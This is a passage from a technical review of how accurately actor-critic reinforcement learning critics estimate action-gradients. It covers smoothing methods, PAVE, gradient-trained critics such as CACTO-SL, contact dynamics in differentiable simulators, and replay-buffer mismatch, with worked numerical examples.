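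With smoothing, the gradient exists even where the reward jumps. Na and Lee prove that smoothing changes the values by at most an amount proportional to σ, but the proof assumes that the reward changes gradually with the action. The bound therefore doesn't cover the step-shaped rewards for which they designed the method. Smoothing also gives a flat region a noticeable slope only within a few standard deviations (σ) of a step.

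Na and Lee compared a deep version, Soft DDPG, with ordinary DDPG on seven tasks, using five runs each. With discrete rewards in place of the usual ones, Soft DDPG had the higher average return on six tasks. It scored 79.5 to DDPG's 12.5 on Walker2d, but its lead on HalfCheetah was well within the variation between runs. On the seventh task, Humanoid, it scored 144 to DDPG's 580. With the original rewards, DDPG did better on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. Smoothing seems to help mainly when the true value is not smooth, and the losses on Humanoid are what one would expect from a high-variance estimate in many dimensions.

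### PAVE and smoothness across states

The methods so far smooth the critic across actions. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) addresses how the critic's slopes change across states. The aim is to stop trained robots from jerking, which wastes energy and wears out motors. Most remedies penalise the actor for changing its action abruptly, but Lee and colleagues argue that it does so because the critic's slopes change abruptly from one state to the next.

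Their analysis starts from the action *a\*(s)* that maximises the critic's value. The slope there is zero, and it must stay zero as the state changes. Differentiating this condition with respect to the state gives

$$\nabla_s a^*(s) = -\big[\nabla^2_{aa}Q_\phi\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{sa}Q_\phi$$

The best action therefore changes quickly with the state if the slope depends strongly on the state, or if the value is nearly flat around its peak. In the linear-quadratic example, the true slope with respect to the action changes by 2.90 per unit of state and 4.90 per unit of action. The best action changes by their ratio, 0.59 per unit of state.

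Policy-Aware Value-field Equalization (PAVE) adds three terms to the critic's loss. The first penalises differences between the critic's slopes at a state and at a slightly perturbed copy of it. The second penalises differences between the slopes at consecutive states of a trajectory. The third preserves the curvature of the critic's peak, because a flat critic would satisfy the first two terms but leave the best action undetermined.

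Lee and colleagues report that PAVE makes actions about as smooth as penalties on the actor do, with competitive returns and no change to the actor's training. Their analysis assumes that the critic has a proper peak, and they also checked how often this holds. The critic curved downwards in every action direction in only 14–47% of the visited states without PAVE, and in 64–100% with it.

### A smoother slope can still be wrong

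Smoothing removes errors that vary quickly with the action but leaves broad errors mostly in place. Averaging over Gaussian shifts with standard deviation μ multiplies an error of the form sin(ωa) by $e^{-\mu^2\omega^2/2}$. At μ = 0.1, this almost entirely removes a ripple with ω = 200 whose slope reaches 2. An error of 0.4 sin(5a) has the same maximum slope but keeps 88% of its amplitude.

The tilted critic from the first example is the extreme case, with a slope of −2 at every action when the true slope at the policy's action is +2. Averaging a straight line doesn't change its slope, so oCPG's estimate would average −2 for any μ, and the actor would still move the wrong way. PAVE's penalties on changes across states can also favour wrong slopes. They are smallest when the slope doesn't depend on the state, but in the linear-quadratic problem the correct dependence is 2.90, and without it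 the best action would be the same in every state.

Smoothed action-values, Soft-DPG, PAVE and oCPG have no targets obtained by differentiating the dynamics, so their critics learn about neighbouring actions only from the rewards and next states in the data. MAGE and TaTD3 use gradient targets that can correct a critic whose slope with respect to the action is wrong, even when the data contain only one action per state, provided that the model's Jacobian is right.

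GProp has no such target either, but it fits its slope to observed outcomes. If the agent tried actions of 0.9 and 1.1 in the tilted critic's state, it would get true values of 3.79 and 4.19, and the deviator would learn the correct slope of +2. An ordinary critic could learn the same slope from these two outcomes. The tilted critic predicts 4.2 and 3.8 for these actions, and TD learning would correct both errors. So without a model, trying varied actions matters at least as much as the choice of slope estimator.

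## Do more accurate slopes produce better policies?

More accurate slopes coincided with better policies in small, smooth problems, but slope training did not raise the final return on a harder walking task. MAGE and TaTD3 generally did at least as well as algorithms that trained the critic on values alone, but errors in their learned models, which exact derivatives avoid, make those results harder to interpret.

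### A problem with a known answer

Schramm and colleagues tested slope training on their one-dimensional problem, in which the action becomes the next state. They trained the same two critics, a quadratic formula and a neural network, but added squared-error terms for the action-gradient and the state-gradient, each with a weight of 1. The slope targets came from the exact derivatives of the dynamics and the reward. The table gives mean squared errors over five random seeds.

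| Critic | Error in | Values only | Values and slopes | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula | Value | 0.041 | 0.0105 | 3.9 |
| Quadratic formula | Slope | 0.193 | 0.0316 | 6.1 |
| Quadratic formula | Policy | 0.038 | 0.00503 | 7.6 |
| Neural network | Value | 0.0445 | 0.0125 | 3.6 |
| Neural network | Slope | 0.433 | 0.0214 | 20 |
| Neural network | Policy | 0.0167 | 0.00135 | 12 |

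Accurate slopes can help even though this experiment has no actor, because the policy picks the action at the critic's peak, where the slope crosses zero. If the slope there is wrong by *e* and the curvature is *c*, the peak is off by about *e*/*c*. The reward alone gives this problem a curvature of 2, and the value of the next state adds to it, so the action error should be less than half the slope error. Consistent with this, the network's typical slope error fell from 0.66 to 0.15, and its typical action error fell from 0.13 to 0.04.

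The value error fell as well, so the better policy may not be due to the slopes alone. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across seeds, the network's improvements in slope and policy are statistically significant at the 5% level, while its improvement in value is not.

The paper describes the optimal policy as a = s + 1, clipped to the allowed range, but this rule is not optimal once actions cannot exceed 1. Starting from 0, an agent that jumps straight to 1 and stays there earns a return of 1.0, while one that stops at 0.5 on the way earns 1.43. Schramm and colleagues probably measured errors against the correct solution instead. If they had used the clipped rule, a critic that had learned the correct values would show a value error above 0.1, not 0.0125.

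### A walking robot in a differentiable simulator

Schramm and colleagues also trained SAC on Ant, a four-legged walker, in a simulator that returns exact derivatives. They compared an ordinary critic with one whose loss also included slope terms, weighted 1 for the state-gradient and 0.1 for the action-gradient. The two versions were otherwise identical. With the slope terms, the agent learned faster and more smoothly at first, and the critic's values on 1,000 held-out states settled earlier and fluctuated less. The final returns were comparable.

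This is the most direct test of slope training with exact derivatives and a real actor, but it covers only one task, five seeds and one choice of weights. Schramm and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also do not report slope errors for Ant, so the slopes may have become more accurate without benefiting the policy, or they may not have improved much in the first place.

### Slopes from trajectory optimisation

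The algorithm in *CACTO-SL* minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. It gets its slope targets from trajectory optimisation, which searches for the lowest-cost path from a given starting state. This search is fast but often stops at a local optimum, so an actor suggests better starting guesses. Each round has four steps.

1. A solver optimises trajectories from random starting states. In the first round it starts from a naive guess.
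2. A backward pass along each trajectory computes the derivative of the remaining cost with respect to the state. The algorithm stores this derivative in the replay buffer with the transition.
3. The critic, which takes only the state and the time as input, learns from both the costs and the stored derivatives.
4. The actor learns to choose actions with a low cost according to the critic, and its trajectories become the solver's starting guesses in the next round.

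The critic has no action input, so its state-gradient reaches the actor through the Jacobian of the known dynamics, as in Werbos's dual heuristic programming. This Jacobian determines how much each component of the state-gradient affects the actor. If the action is an acceleration and a time step lasts 0.1 seconds, one unit of acceleration changes the next velocity by 0.1 and the next position by 0.005. An error in the value's derivative with respect to velocity then affects the actor 20 times as much as an equal error in its derivative with respect to position.

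The experiments compared this algorithm with its predecessor, CACTO, which trains the critic on values alone. The task was to reach a target quickly while avoiding three elliptical obstacles, and each algorithm had five runs. For a point mass controlled by its acceleration, the solver had to optimise 92% fewer trajectories with slope training. Computation time fell from 111 to 49 minutes without parallel computing, but by only 7% on ten processor cores. For a simple car model, the time on ten cores fell from 10 hours to a little over six. The results also varied less between runs, and the actor's guesses helped the solver find better trajectories.

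It is hard to say how much of this came from the slopes. On the point mass, CACTO optimised 25 trajectories for every 80 network updates. The new version optimised 200 for every 1,000 updates at first and 200 for every 15,000 later. Both stopped after 50,000 updates, so the reduction in trajectories came largely from the new schedule. The main finding is that the policy did no worse with far less data. The critic also changed from rectified linear units to sine units. *CACTO-SL* reports no run of the old algorithm with the new schedule and units, which would separate their effects from that of the slopes.

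With the slope terms in the loss, a critic with sine units found the low-cost region between the obstacles, while one with rectified linear units missed it even after 10,000 updates.

### When gradient accuracy and return disagree

In other experiments, agents learned well from inaccurate gradients. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) studied proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), two widely used methods for stochastic policies. Their gradient estimates often correlated poorly with the true gradient, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative, yet the agents kept improving.

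Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, used the same kind of measurement to compare different versions of a task. The policy chose either torques or target velocities or positions, which a simple controller converted into torques. At 20 points during training, they estimated the true gradient from ten million samples and compared its direction with that of the gradients from PPO's usual batches of 64. On Reacher, a robot arm that must touch a target, the policy learned better in the versions where the gradients were less accurate. The same was true on a walking task for the first 700,000 steps, after which the pattern reversed.

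Good performance can itself make gradients less accurate, so these correlations do not show that accuracy is useless. Near an optimum the true gradient is small, so the same amount of noise changes the estimate's direction more. Schneider and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they also tested the effect of accuracy directly by training on batches of 100,000 samples. With target positions or velocities, the agent learned faster and reached a better final policy, but with torques it still did poorly. The researchers compared the agents after equal numbers of gradient steps, although each accurate step used over 1,500 times as much data. The test therefore shows that accuracy can help, but not that it is worth the extra data.

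*IADD-TR* (2026) tested a correction to the critic's training on Hopper, a one-legged robot, while keeping the actor and the data fixed. At every tested stage of the actor's training, the corrected critic gave policy gradients closer in direction to a reference computed from sampled returns. The paper cautions that better alignment does not guarantee a higher return.

All three studies concern stochastic policy gradients, in which the critic's values weight the actions that the policy tried, and none measures a critic's action-gradient. They show that more accurate gradients do not always come with higher returns, but the reasons may differ for an actor that follows the critic's slope.

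### A rough direction can be enough

A small step improves the policy whenever its direction is less than 90 degrees from the true gradient. Random errors also average out over many steps. Suppose each update has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the true gradient, and the rest is independent noise. Over 100 updates, the useful parts add up to 10 and the noise to about 10, so the total movement has a cosine similarity of about 0.7. This could explain much of what Ilyas and colleagues observed.

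Averaging explains less about critics, because a critic's slope error can stay nearly the same from one update to the next, in which case it does not average out. If the error in the example were identical each time, the cosine would still be 0.1 after 100 updates. oCPG's success with very noisy slope estimates is evidence that actors tolerate random errors, but not that they tolerate persistent ones.

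Persistent errors can still be cheap if the critic has a single peak close to the true one. The actor then stops at a distance of about *e*/*c* from the best action, and it loses only

$$\frac{e^2}{2c}$$

in value. In the linear-quadratic example the curvature is 4.90, so a slope error of 0.45 costs 0.021, or about 1.3% of the value. Reducing the error to 0.1 would cut the squared slope error twentyfold but save only about 1.2% of the value. Five runs on Ant would not detect a difference of that size. The calculation does not apply to critics with false peaks, such as the rippled one.

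Abbas-Turki and colleagues deliberately accepted a less accurate slope target when training their option-pricing critic. They held the action fixed while differentiating the next state's value with respect to the current state. This would be correct if the actor were optimal. With an approximate actor it biases the target, but they considered it more stable than also differentiating through the actor.

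### Optimisers rescale the gradient

Most deep actors learn with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. If a critic's slopes were all half their correct size, Adam would cancel the error almost completely. It would not correct slopes that are too large in some states and too small in others, because the actor's gradient is averaged over states before Adam rescales it.

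Adam also changes the direction of accurate gradients. If the exact gradient for two weights is (100, 1), the first Adam step changes both weights by the same amount. The cosine between this step and the gradient is 0.71, so the actor's update loses some of the slope's accuracy.

There is little evidence on how much this matters. Ilyas and colleagues note that the steps their agents took were as poorly aligned with the true gradient as the raw estimates were, so rescaling did not correct the direction. Training an actor with and without Adam, on both accurate and inaccurate critic slopes, would test the explanation directly.

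### An accurate slope can lead to a poor local optimum

The slope describes only how value changes near the current action, so following even an exact slope can lead to an action or trajectory that is worse than a very different one.

A toy problem in *CACTO-SL* shows how an inaccurate critic can help. The cost has three local minima, and which one the solver reaches depends on the region it starts in, so the cost it achieves jumps at the boundaries between regions. Within each region, the exact slope leads to that region's minimum, however poor. The critic cannot represent a jump, so it smooths the boundary. After one round of training, fewer starting states led to the worst minimum. Giving the slope term more weight smoothed the boundaries further, which can help the actor improve faster. But too much smoothing hides real differences between regions and may keep the actor from the best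 minimum.

The Reacher results fit the same explanation. Accurate gradients did not help in the torque version, and when Schneider and colleagues plotted PPO's loss for that version, they found a rugged surface with many local optima. But they plotted the loss along only two random directions among the many in which the actor's weights can move. Two versions of the walking task also had similar surfaces but very different performance.

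Inaccurate gradients might cause the same problem. In *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) trained a hopping robot by differentiating through a simulator. They believe large gradient errors steered an earlier method, SHAC, towards poor local optima. They infer this from the higher return of a version designed to avoid those errors, and did not examine the optima directly.

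### Contacts make exact slopes less useful

When a foot hits the ground or starts to slip, forces change abruptly. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified friction force that rises from −1 to +1 over a narrow range of width ν. Its exact derivative is 2/ν inside the range and zero outside.

Suppose ν is 0.01 and the policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to an action at the centre of the range. About 0.4% of the sampled actions fall inside the range, where the derivative is 200, so the average derivative is 0.80, the correct slope of the average force. But a batch of 100 samples has about a two-in-three chance of missing the range entirely, and the estimated slope is then zero.

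The critic loss may also matter here. When slope targets vary sharply between neighbouring actions and the critic cannot fit every change, a squared loss pulls its slope towards the average target, which is 0.80 in this example. A loss that grows linearly with large errors, such as MAGE's, pulls the slope towards the median, which is zero, so the critic's slope would not reflect the contact at all.

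Differentiating through many steps makes the problem worse. For a gradient through H steps, Georgiev and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error that contains the maximum size of the dynamics Jacobian raised to the power H − 1. If that size is 1.5 and H is 32, the factor is about 290,000. A gradient target that bootstraps after one step avoids this growth, but it still contains the Jacobian of any contact in that step.

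Georgiev and colleagues' algorithm, AHAC, adjusts the number of steps during training to avoid stiff contacts. Its average return over five locomotion tasks was 40% higher than PPO's, with ten runs per task. This suggests that reducing gradient errors can improve policies, but performance did not improve when they ran many simulations in parallel and cut each trajectory at its first stiff contact. On Ant, the best fixed number of steps for SHAC covered about one cycle of the robot's gait, so the number of steps may matter for reasons other than gradient accuracy. AHAC also trains its critic on values alone, so these results concern derivatives passed through the simulator to the actor, not slope-trained critics.

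*DiffContact* (2026) notes that gradients computed through a simulator can be less effective than estimates that use no derivatives when the dynamics are stiff or not smooth. Softening the simulated contacts makes the gradients more informative but changes the physics. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) keeps the stiff contacts in the simulation and smooths only the gradients, by combining derivatives from randomly perturbed versions of each contact. The resulting gradients are deliberately not the exact derivatives of the simulated motion. The paper claims that a policy trained with them was the first to transfer from a differentiable simulator to a real humanoid robot without further training.

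Contacts might explain why slope training helped in Schramm and colleagues' one-dimensional problem but did not raise the final return on Ant. The one-dimensional problem has no contacts, and the tasks in *CACTO-SL* represent obstacles as smooth costs. But Ant also has many more dimensions, and the experiment on it used a different algorithm. Repeating the comparison on a large task without contacts would show which difference matters.

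### Slopes at the wrong states or actions

D'Oro and Jaśkowski's bound on the policy-gradient error covers slopes only at the current policy's states and actions, and so does Debes and Tuytelaars's extension of it. But a replay buffer contains other states and actions.

*Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the exact policy gradient with one computed from a learned critic and replayed states. It assumes that the critic's slope error is at most ε, that the actor's Jacobian has size at most A, and that the exact gradient in any single state has size at most G. By the triangle inequality, the difference between the two averaged gradients is then at most

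$$A\,\varepsilon + 2\,G\,D$$

where D is the total variation distance between the two state distributions, meaning the share of probability that would have to move to make them equal. Training on slopes reduces ε but leaves the second term unchanged.

The second term alone can reverse the update. For example, an actor might have one weight that sets the action in two states, where the true slopes are +3 and −1. If the current policy visits the second state 80% of the time, the average slope is −0.2 and the weight should fall. If the buffer contains the two states equally often, the average is +1 and the weight rises, even though both slopes are exact. Older data can cancel the benefit of a better critic, though the success of TD3 and SAC suggests that this mismatch is often tolerable.

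Storing Jacobians in the buffer, as Schramm and colleagues suggest, gives the critic slope targets at past actions, whereas MAGE's targets are at the actor's current action. In the linear-quadratic example, the true slope changes by 4.90 per unit of action, so the slope at a stored action 0.2 away from the current one differs by 0.98. That is more than twice the size of the slope at the current action, −0.45. The critic can still get this slope right by learning the curvature, but its loss doesn't measure the slope error at the current action.

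Neither paper compares the two choices. The question does not arise in the one-dimensional problem, because the training data cover all states and actions evenly. On Ant, resetting the simulator to each stored state and differentiating at the actor's current action would remove the mismatch in actions, but it would require one extra simulated step per sample.
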